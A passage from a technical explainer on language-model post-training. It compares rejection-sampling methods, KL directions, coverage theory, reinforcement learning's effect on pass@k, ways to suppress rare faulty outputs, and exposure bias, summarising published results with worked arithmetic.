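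*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation spent on sampling by using each batch several times. In the "Grow" step, the model writes many translations of each sentence and a reward model scores them. In the "Improve" steps, the model trains on the translations that score above a threshold, then on those above a higher threshold, and so on.

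Filtering at 0.7 and then at 0.9 leaves the same texts as filtering at 0.9 alone, so the lower thresholds don't change the final subset. They help with fitting, because the best subset is small and a large model soon overfits to it. The method therefore trains on larger subsets first and lowers the learning rate as it goes.

The results for German-to-English translation separate the effects of sampling and selection:

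| Training | Average reward (out of 100) | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 | 16 million |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 | 32 million |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |

Most of the first round's gain came from selection, since unfiltered samples added only one point. Drawing new samples from the improved model then added another 5.3 points. The comparison with PPO is less informative, because PPO is sensitive to its settings and the scores come from the reward model used in training. But people rated ReST's translations above those of the model trained only on human translations.

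Singh and colleagues' version, ReST-EM, drops the human-written outputs and goes back to the base model before each round of training. It is named after expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. Here, one step forms a target by multiplying the current model's probabilities by the reward, and the other fits the model to that target. After k exact rounds, the model's distribution is proportional to π₀(x) · r(x)ᵏ. If rewards are 0 or 1, then r(x)ᵏ = r(x), so, again, exact accept-or-reject rounds after the first change nothing.

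The researchers trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. In mathematics, the largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. It reached 40.3% when they instead trained it once on three times as many samples from the base model. New samples from an improved model therefore helped slightly more than extra samples from the original, but the researchers didn't repeat the runs to measure random variation. In programming, a second round made the results worse while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests overfitting.

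Going back to the base model made little difference on the programming problems, but gave much better results on HumanEval, the separate programming test. Singh and colleagues also compared model-written with human-written solutions, using one solution for each of about 5,000 mathematics problems, and found that the model learned more from its own solutions.

### Rejection sampling inside a larger recipe

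Rejection sampling can also connect two stages of reinforcement learning, as in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The researchers first trained a model with reinforcement learning on reasoning, then drew several replies per prompt from it and kept the correct ones. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. They fine-tuned the original base model on all 800,000 and then ran another stage of reinforcement learning.

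The reasoning examples were on-policy for the model that wrote them but off-policy for the base model trained on them, which might have produced some of them very rarely. Fine-tuning therefore passed on what was learned in the first stage while removing habits that that stage's rewards had allowed.

### How much do rounds lose to policy gradients?

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared frequent rejection sampling with policy gradients on mathematics problems. Each iteration drew 1,024 prompts, with four replies per prompt for the main methods. RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, trains only on the correct replies. RAFT++ adds GRPO's correction for changes in the model since sampling and its limit on how far each token's probability can move. Reinforce is a basic policy-gradient method, which here gave correct replies a reward of 1 and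 incorrect ones −1. The scores are averages over three benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models while learning only from correct replies. The small gap makes sense because, just after sampling, rewards of 1 and −1 give exactly twice the average update of rewards of 1 and 0, since the average of ∇log π over the model's own replies is zero. Penalizing incorrect replies therefore doesn't change the average direction at the start, though it does affect the noise in each update and what happens as the samples go out of date. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that training on a model's own correct replies limited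 forgetting about as well as GRPO.

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed down and fell behind. Its replies had lost variety sooner, so it found fewer new solutions. Xiong and colleagues conclude that incorrect replies help to maintain exploration. Another possible cause, though this is conjecture, is that RAFT++ also loses variety on prompts the model already solves every time. GRPO learns nothing from a group of four correct replies, whereas RAFT++ makes those four more likely and the other correct replies the model could have written less likely. Each pass over an easy prompt would therefore remove a little variety at random.

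The researchers also tried to find out why GRPO is better than Reinforce. Removing prompts whose four replies were all incorrect helped Reinforce the most, and they conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores such prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting each group's average reward also reduces the update from an all-incorrect group to zero, and the variant that did this didn't improve the reward.

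### Sampling only once

*Scaling Online RLVR Done Right with Decoupled Generation & Optimization* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) argues that developers can draw all the samples before training starts. The starting model writes eight replies to each prompt, and each reply gets a weight of exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over those eight. Training then maximises the weighted likelihood of the replies. This minimises forward KL to the same tilted model that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches by minimising reverse KL.

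With rewards of 0 or 1 and the post's β of 0.1, this is nearly the same as rejection sampling. If one of the eight replies is correct, it gets a weight of about 8 and the others get about 0.0004 each. Dividing by Z makes the weights for each prompt add up to 8, so easy prompts don't outweigh hard ones. But if all eight replies are wrong, each gets a weight of 1, and the model trains on its own mistakes. On average this has no effect at first, though repeated passes can make the model memorise those mistakes.

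In tests with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the results were close to GRPO's and took much less time:

| Method | School mathematics | Training time | Competition mathematics | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.7% | – | 55.8% | – |
| Human-written or curated solutions | 88.4% | 2.9 hours | 57.3% | 5.9 hours |
| GRPO | 90.0% | 45.4 hours | 61.4% | 55.7 hours |
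| Samples drawn once, weighted | 90.7% | 6.8 hours | 62.0% | 13.8 hours |

The post calls its reformulation exact, and the two objectives do share an optimum. But eight replies only roughly approximate the tilted distribution, and the two directions of KL penalise a real model's errors differently. The lead over GRPO in school mathematics is about nine problems on the standard test of 1,319, which could be due to chance, and the starting model already solved most of these problems. A single round of sampling is least likely to be enough when success is rare at first and only an improved model would produce useful examples.

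### Self-training with and without selection

Without selection, repeated training on a model's own output can only lose information. Suppose a model writes N texts and its successor reproduces their frequencies exactly. Each kind of text keeps the same share on average, but the actual shares drift at random, and a kind missing from one round never comes back. With N = 100, a kind of text with a 1% share has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round. The chance that two random texts are of different kinds falls by 1% per round on average, so it halves in about 69 rounds.

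In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the result "model collapse". They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. Rare content disappeared first, and errors accumulated over generations. Keeping 10% of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage. Real models also misjudge texts they haven't seen, as in LeBrun and colleagues' experiment, so random drift isn't the only reason they lose content.

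In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a loop in which people or a reward model choose among a model's outputs and the next model trains on the chosen outputs. With many candidates, each round approaches a soft tilt. This selection raises the average reward, and the model eventually produces only the highest-scoring outputs.

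Errors in the reward build up in the same way. If β = 1 and the reward overrates some behaviour by 1.4 points in each round, the total error after ten rounds is 14 points, enough to raise that behaviour from one in a million to about half of the output. A correctness test avoids this build-up as long as it is reliable, but the mix of correct replies still drifts at random.

Mixing in original text limits both problems. In the example of the curt and polite replies, suppose each round tilts the latest model's output with β = 1 and then mixes it with text in the original proportions. If half of each round's training text is original, the polite reply's share settles at 34%. With one tenth, it settles at 86%, and with none it approaches 100%. Gulcehre and colleagues kept the human translations in ReST's training data for this reason, although those translations also had to pass the reward threshold.

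## Which method reaches rare behaviours?

A rare behaviour can be desirable, like the admissions of error in the earlier example, or dangerous, like a coding agent deleting a user's files. Developers want to make the desirable behaviours common and eliminate the dangerous ones. Both are harder than changing a frequent behaviour, because a reward can only act on texts that a person or a model has written.

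### The odds of sampling a rare behaviour

A behaviour with probability p is absent from n independent samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is 37%. It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. The table gives the chance of at least one example for other cases:

| Probability of the behaviour | 8 samples | 512 samples | 100,000 samples |
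|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 40% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 0.05% | 9.5% |

GRPO often samples eight rollouts per prompt. A good reply that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts would be missing from more than 99% of these groups of eight, and those groups can't reinforce it directly, however high its reward.

The same odds apply to human text drawn at random. But a corpus can be very large, and its editors don't have to draw at random. They can search for examples, repeat them or pay people to write more, so they can choose the behaviour's share of the corpus. This only works if someone can find or write the examples. Nobody can add the solution to an unsolved problem, but a reward function that can check solutions will reward a correct one if the model ever writes it.

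Filtering can also remove a bad behaviour from the training corpus entirely. Unlike labelling, it leaves the model no examples from which to learn that the behaviour is wrong, which may be why filtering alone worked badly for Maini and colleagues.

### What a missed behaviour costs

Suppose 1% of the target distribution consists of one kind of reply, and a model never writes that kind but otherwise matches the target. Its other probabilities are then all 1/0.99 times their target values, so its reverse KL is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Its forward KL is infinite. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves the general rule for reverse KL. If a target consists of separate components, a model that reproduces just one of them perfectly has a reverse KL of minus the logarithm of that component's weight, and the components it leaves out add nothing further.

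Real language models give every text at least a tiny probability, so the infinite penalty never quite applies. These are the costs as the model's share of the 1% behaviour shrinks:

| Model's share of the behaviour | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.220 | 0.010 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.010 |

Each further tenfold drop in how often the model produces the behaviour raises forward KL by about 0.023, while reverse KL has almost stopped rising by the time the rate reaches one in a million. The behaviour also still appears in one of every hundred texts in the corpus, even if the model has nearly stopped producing it. In the model's own samples, it appears less often as the model loses it, which leaves fewer chances to restore it.

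*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that to give every training text positive probability, as forward KL requires, a model must also give some to unseen texts between and around them. So removing a bad behaviour from the corpus doesn't force the model's probability of it to zero.

### Does reverse KL lose modes by itself?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the common view that reverse KL loses modes and forward KL keeps them doesn't carry over well to reinforcement learning. That view held when they fitted a single bell curve to a target with several peaks, but a flexible model recovered the target's shape under either direction of KL. Large language models are very flexible, so if training reduces the variety of their outputs, the target itself may have little variety.

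Their argument follows from the tilting formula. For any two replies,

log [tilted(x₁)/tilted(x₂)] = log [π₀(x₁)/π₀(x₂)] + [r(x₁) − r(x₂)]/β

If two replies are equally likely under the base model, a small difference in reward can make one far more likely than the other under the target. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the better reply becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely. Two correct answers usually have the same reward, so their ratio stays the same as in the base model, and no value of β makes the rarer one relatively more likely.

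When two replies differ in both base probability and reward, β determines which is more likely in the target. In one example, the first reply has a base probability of 1.7% and a reward of 0.75, and the second has a base probability of 0.26% and a reward of 1. The two are equally likely in the target when β is about 0.13. The first is more likely when β is higher than that, and the second when β is lower.

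GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The base model preferred 1. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1. The target can't fully explain this, because equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, and the runs that ended on 2 even reversed its preference. Random drift and the tendency of frequent answers to get more reinforcement probably contributed to the collapse.

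The remedy is to change the reward. In each batch, the program takes the good reply with the highest probability under the base model and uses it as an anchor. Every other good reply gets the anchor's reward plus β · log(π₀(anchor)/π₀(reply)), which exactly cancels the base model's bias towards the anchor. With β = 0.01, a reply a thousand times less likely than the anchor needs a bonus of only 0.07. With this change, many runs produced 1s and 2s about equally often. On creative questions, one version of the method gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.0 for both the base model and GRPO, although it scored below the base model on a measure of variety in meaning. The bonus only applies to replies that appear in a batch, so it helps a model keep a rare good reply more than it helps the model find one.

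The conference version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), states the claim more carefully. It says that the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises, which leaves some role for the direction of KL.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses what happens when a model can't reach its target, for rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose training can reach only two models. One writes varied answers, is right 98% of the time and has a KL of 0.5 from the base. The other writes nearly the same answer every time, is right 99% of the time and has a KL of 5. The objective is accuracy minus β times KL, so the repetitive model scores higher whenever β is below 0.01/4.5, or about 0.002. The ideal target at such a small β would still contain the base model's full mix of correct answers, but a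 limited model trained towards it can lose almost all variety to gain one percentage point of accuracy.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards common answers to maximising average reward. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove its source. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. A correct answer that appears a tenth as often as another then gets ten times the reward each time it appears, which cancels the advantage of being common. As with the anchor, the model has to produce an answer before this method can reinforce it.

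Forward KL also has a drawback when the model can't fit the target, because it can make the model put too much probability where the target has little. Suppose the target is two equally weighted bell curves, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best single bell curve under forward KL is centred at 0 with a variance of 10. It puts 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has only 2.3%. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) describes this as a general problem of models that are too simple for their data, and notes that researchers have recommended reverse KL when sample quality matters more than coverage. For language models, the low-probability region consists of bad text. *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (2023) warns that fitting another distribution to a language model by forward KL can exaggerate the model's already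 unreliable tails.

Nor does forward KL guarantee good coverage in practice, since the models that LeBrun and colleagues trained by maximum likelihood still underestimated rare sentences.

### What does coverage theory add?

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves how much a base model has to cover for different kinds of preference training to work. It compares reinforcement learning with offline contrastive methods, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of replies that people have ranked, without a separate reward model or new samples.

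Song and colleagues define two conditions. Global coverage requires that, for some constant C, no policy the method might consider makes any reply more than C times as likely as the base model does. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the base model. DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

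DPO's loss doesn't penalize a model for writing replies that are missing from the ranked pairs. Suppose the base model writes two replies 50% of the time each and never writes a third, so the pairs don't include the third, and people like the first two equally. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the replies in a pair, so a model that writes the three replies 30%, 30% and 40% of the time has the same loss as the base model. The third reply could be gibberish or harmful, and the data would contain no sign of it. In reinforcement learning, the same model would write the third reply in 40% of its samples and receive an enormous KL penalty. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the KL of a model trained this way from the base can't exceed 2R/β.

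This proof doesn't apply to weighted maximum likelihood. Any probability the model gives to the third reply lowers the likelihood of the first two, so the loss discourages that reply. The weakness is specific to methods that use contrastive losses on fixed pairs, which Song and colleagues call "offline".

A KL penalty on the model's own samples doesn't require scoring those samples. When this penalty was added on a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the model's KL from the base fell from 44.9 to 27.1, and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 42% to 46%. The model's own samples are useful here because they show where it has put probability on outputs the dataset doesn't cover.

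Shared parameters complicate all the arithmetic about unseen replies. In a small example adapted from Song and colleagues, three replies start out equally likely, and the model scores the second as the average of the first and third. The data contains only the second and third replies and ranks the second higher. To widen the gap between them, the model has to raise the first reply's score even further. By the time the second reply is about seven times as likely as the third, the first has risen from 33% to 87%, although no one sampled it, and the second has fallen to 12%. This kind of generalisation can make a rare behaviour more likely, whether it is good or bad.

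In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage in a pretrained model, by the measure described in the introduction, is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N selection to succeed. Suppose 10% of the corpus's replies to a task are correct, and only 1% of the corpus's replies are more than 100 times rarer in the model's samples than in the corpus. Choosing the best of roughly 1,000 samples will then fail at most about 10% of the time.

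In the simplest example, a behaviour makes up a share p of the corpus. With many more than 1/p training texts, maximum likelihood estimates the behaviour's frequency to within a factor of two. With fewer, the behaviour may be missing from the data, in which case the fitted model gives it zero probability and the forward KL is infinite. The coverage measure worsens by only p, because the model has lost only that share of the corpus. A model can therefore have excellent average coverage and still lack an important rare behaviour.

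The usual training loss is an even poorer guide. On a graph-reasoning task, the KL from the data to the model kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted the success of best-of-N more accurately than KL did. One reason is that KL adds up over all the tokens of a text, so it can be large for long texts even when the model covers them well enough for selection.

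### Can reinforcement learning go beyond its starting model?

If reinforcement learning depends on what the model already samples, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A problem that the model solves with probability p contributes 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k at high k shows whether rare correct answers have survived training.

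Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% but lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%. Someone who can check hundreds of answers would do better with the original model, even though the trained model is more likely to be right on a single try.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with rewards from checked answers did better than their base models with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128.

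Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The base model solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning. The researchers conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that distillation from a stronger model can add new reasoning.

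Those results cover models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the training recipes of early 2025, so they don't establish a limit on the method. Since a language model gives every text some probability, no test can show that the starting model was incapable of producing a solution, only that it didn't produce one in a given number of attempts.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL, a recipe for longer training, kept extending the range of solvable problems on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar tasks, but plateaued on others. NVIDIA, whose researchers developed ProRL, describes a successor called BroRL that gets past such plateaus by drawing more rollouts. This could work because going from 8 to 512 rollouts raises the chance of sampling a one-in-1,000 solution at least once from under 1% to 40% (see the table of sampling odds).

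*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how practice on solvable problems can make others solvable. If a solution takes 20 steps and each succeeds half the time, a full attempt succeeds about once in a million times, and pass@256 is 0.02%. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 80%, a full attempt succeeds 1.2% of the time and pass@256 is 95%. The model could already do every step before the practice, but it was very unlikely to produce the whole solution in any realistic number of samples. On this account, much of the dispute is about what counts as a new skill.

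Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling pass@256 scores can hide real gains. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from checking answers.) If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 100%, so further training on it can't raise the score but can still reduce variety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

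During that training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. Some of these changes could be chance, since a problem with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. It updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such groups because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves zero when every rollout fails. This experiment skipped the subtraction and gave each failed rollout a reward of −1, so training made the wrong answers the model had tried less likely and left more probability for everything else. Training can therefore make a correct answer more likely even if the model has never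 sampled it.

They built this into a method that mostly trains on problems the model has not yet solved. These are its pass@256 scores, next to those of a basic policy-gradient method:

| Benchmark | Base model | Basic policy gradient | Training focused on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
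| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method clearly prevents losses. The evidence that it goes beyond the base model is weaker, because the first three scores are almost unchanged and the ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is only three of the exam's 30 questions.

The largest reported gains came from adding outside text. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each problem 256 times to find those at the edge of a model's ability. They chose ten that the model solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that it never solved, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20, and then ran GRPO. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas plain reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5. The small corpus of solutions made the rare behaviour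 frequent enough to reinforce. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' view that distillation can add behaviours missing from a model's own samples.

A model's internal features provide a different kind of evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. Reinforcement learning may have created these features, or it may have linked something the model already represented to reasoning.

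*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends treating preserving rare correct answers, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate goals, which a single reward for correctness combines. Its method preserves the model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and most of the benefit comes from not losing that ability. Discovering new answers still requires something more, such as search, tools or a teacher. The evidence as a whole supports this division. Standard training with few rollouts loses rare solutions, but that is a fault of particular recipes. Reinforcement learning can make practically unreachable solutions reachable when the model practises their parts or gets help with the first success.

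### Making rare bad behaviour disappear

For bad behaviour, pass@k is the probability that a person who tries k times will get the behaviour at least once. A harmful reply with a probability of 0.001 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts. Even with no attacker, a fault that occurs once in a million replies will occur about 1,000 times a day in a service that sends a billion replies a day.

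Own-sample tilting has difficulty removing rare faults, even though its target gives them almost no probability. Suppose a behaviour has a base probability of one in a million and a reward of −10, all other replies get 0, and β = 0.1. The tilt multiplies the behaviour's probability by e⁻¹⁰⁰, or effectively zero. But a model that still produces it once in a million replies has a reverse KL from that target of only about 0.0001, because reverse KL weights the large penalty for each occurrence by how often the model produces it. About 90% of training runs of 100,000 rollouts would never contain the behaviour, and in those runs a harsher penalty doesn't help.

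Developers who already know what a rare behaviour looks like can write examples of it for the training corpus, without waiting for the model to produce one. They can then apply unlikelihood training to those examples or label them "bad". Filtering the corpus is less effective because, even if a filter removes 99% of the bad examples, the model may still produce the behaviour by generalising from other text.

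Before deciding what to train on, developers need to know how often a faulty behaviour occurs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates this from each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour. That probability is close to zero for most prompts, so the risk comes from the few worst among the huge number that users will eventually send. The method extrapolates to that larger number from the test prompts most likely to produce the behaviour.

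As a simplified example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the worst in 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the worst prompt in a million will produce the behaviour about 1% of the time. This lets a developer anticipate a failure that no test has yet produced. The forecast also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and a deliberate attacker's may not.

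Developers can use the same differences between prompts to train against rare faults. If an adversarial prompt raises a behaviour's probability from one in a million to 10%, a group of eight rollouts will contain at least one example 57% of the time, which the reward can then penalise. Korbak and colleagues' automated attacks showed that such prompts aren't necessarily hard to find.

Training on these prompts changes the model's behaviour on these prompts first. Developers are worried about the fault in ordinary use, where it is still too rare to sample, so they have to rely on the correction carrying over to ordinary use. The fault's rarity also makes it difficult to measure whether this has happened. If a fault occurred once in a million replies before training, a developer would need about three million replies without one to conclude with 95% confidence that it had become rarer.

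## What does each method do about the model's own mistakes?

Exposure bias arises because, during maximum likelihood training, a model always continues text written by a person. If it favours a wrong word, the loss goes up, but the next prediction still follows the person's text, so the mistake doesn't affect it. When the model generates text, the wrong word becomes part of the context. The model then has to continue from text that may resemble nothing in its training data, which can make another error more likely.

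Errors add up even without that effect. Suppose each token has a 0.001 chance of being a mistake from which the model never recovers. A text of 1,000 tokens then avoids such mistakes 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a text of 10,000 tokens almost never does. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves for the length instead. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model can take ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of having made no mistakes falls to s. It has an even chance of getting through 693 tokens without a mistake at an error rate of 0.001, and 6,931 tokens at 0.0001.

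That calculation keeps the error rate constant. Exposure bias means that the rate goes up after a mistake. The table gives the expected number of wrong tokens if the rate is 0.001 while the text so far is sound, under three assumptions about what follows an error:

| Length of text | Later tokens unaffected | Bad stretches last five tokens on average | Every later token is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
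| 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 368 |

If a model can't recover from a mistake, lengthening the text from 10 to 100 tokens multiplies the number of wrong tokens by about 90, close to the 100 that quadratic growth would give. If it can recover, the number soon grows in proportion to length. So a model's ability to recover from mistakes matters as much as how often it makes them.

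### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

Researchers first worked this out for imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a known result about learners trained only on the expert's records. If such a learner errs at a rate ε in the situations the expert gets into, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own, and on some tasks it does make that many.

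Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works like this:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy to imitate it.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it and return to step 2.

The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If a car drifts onto the verge, u is small because an expert can steer it back, but if the car goes off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

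For language, DAgger would need an expert to continue the model's faulty text thousands of times. Some tasks already have data that can replace the expert. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to a search system that looks up several passages in turn, where a wrong passage stays in the query for every later step. The list of correct passages shows what the system should fetch next, whatever it has fetched so far. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on situations its own outputs create, but a score for the finished text doesn't show what the model should have written instead.

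### When does the penalty for length disappear?

The comparison between T² and T was long the standard argument against learning from an expert's records alone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the gap is smaller than researchers had thought.

Earlier proofs multiplied the error rate per step, which falls roughly as 1/n with n demonstrations, by the run length T to bound the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run, and by up to T again for the reward lost to that mistake. Foster and colleagues consider complete runs instead. The learner and a deterministic expert act identically until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whether one follows the learner's run or the expert's. Training with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, makes this chance fall as 1/n, however long the run is. A disagreement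 lowers the total reward by at most R, the range of that reward. If R is fixed, as with a single bounded score for a finished text, the bound on lost reward doesn't depend on the run's length.

The result depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The model can represent the expert exactly | Error can grow with length |
| The same parameters choose every step | The number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² if every step also earns its own reward |
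| Training uses the logarithmic loss | The extra factor of T from the older proofs can return |
| The total reward has a fixed range | The shortfall grows in proportion to T |
| The expert is deterministic | The shortfall falls only as 1/√n, and with a reward at every step T² demonstrations may be necessary |

Under the first three assumptions, correcting the learner as it goes can't improve the guarantee for every class of models, even when the expert can recover from any mistake. It can still help with particular tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move varies in a very complicated way, but the right second move makes up for any first move. A learner with only the records has to imitate the complicated first move, but one that can ask the expert questions can learn the simple second move instead.

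Language models share parameters across steps and use the logarithmic loss, so two of the assumptions hold. Human writing isn't deterministic, but with one bounded score per text this only slows learning. The first assumption is the doubtful one, because no model represents exactly how people write. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a model can't match its target, next-token training can produce an error that grows in proportion to length, even though the same model would do much better with different parameters. Every objective that adds up a loss per token has this weakness, including those that DAgger-style methods use. An estimator that avoids it exists in theory but takes far too much computation. The result doesn't apply to rewards for complete texts, because those aren't sums of per-token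 losses.

Foster and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. When a model imitated an expert at controlling a simulated walking figure or playing an Atari game, the shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. It did grow when a language model had to close nested brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex network.

### How far do language models drift?

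Direct measurements of exposure bias disagree. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had a model trained on Wikipedia continue either its own text or real text. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have done much better when continuing real text, especially after longer beginnings. Real text improved automatic quality scores by about 1% at most, with no clear increase as the beginnings grew from 20 to 60 words. After 60-word beginnings, people rated the quality of the continuations 3.61 out of 5 for real text and 3.59 for the model's own. They rated consistency with the beginning 3.93 for real text and 3.80 for the model's own.

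The model could also recover. When He et al. scrambled the words of the real text, quality fell by 6–10%, but the drop shrank as the model kept writing. They suggest that this self-recovery stops small errors from accumulating. Their texts were short, though, and an average quality score is weak evidence about a task in which one wrong step spoils the answer.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* reports that accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length in texts of up to 512 tokens. It compares GPT-2, a small model, with a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia that serves as the expert. Accumulation raised errors by 39% when the model sampled at random, by 61% when it always took the most probable token, and by 70% with beam search, which looks for a highly probable sequence. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, doesn't capture this accumulation because it only tests predictions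 on real text.

These results can be reconciled. Over 512 tokens, random sampling gave 1.39 times the error without accumulation, which is a real but modest effect compared with the theoretical worst case of about 512 times. The two higher figures come from generation methods that maximum likelihood training doesn't optimize for and that are known to make models repeat themselves.

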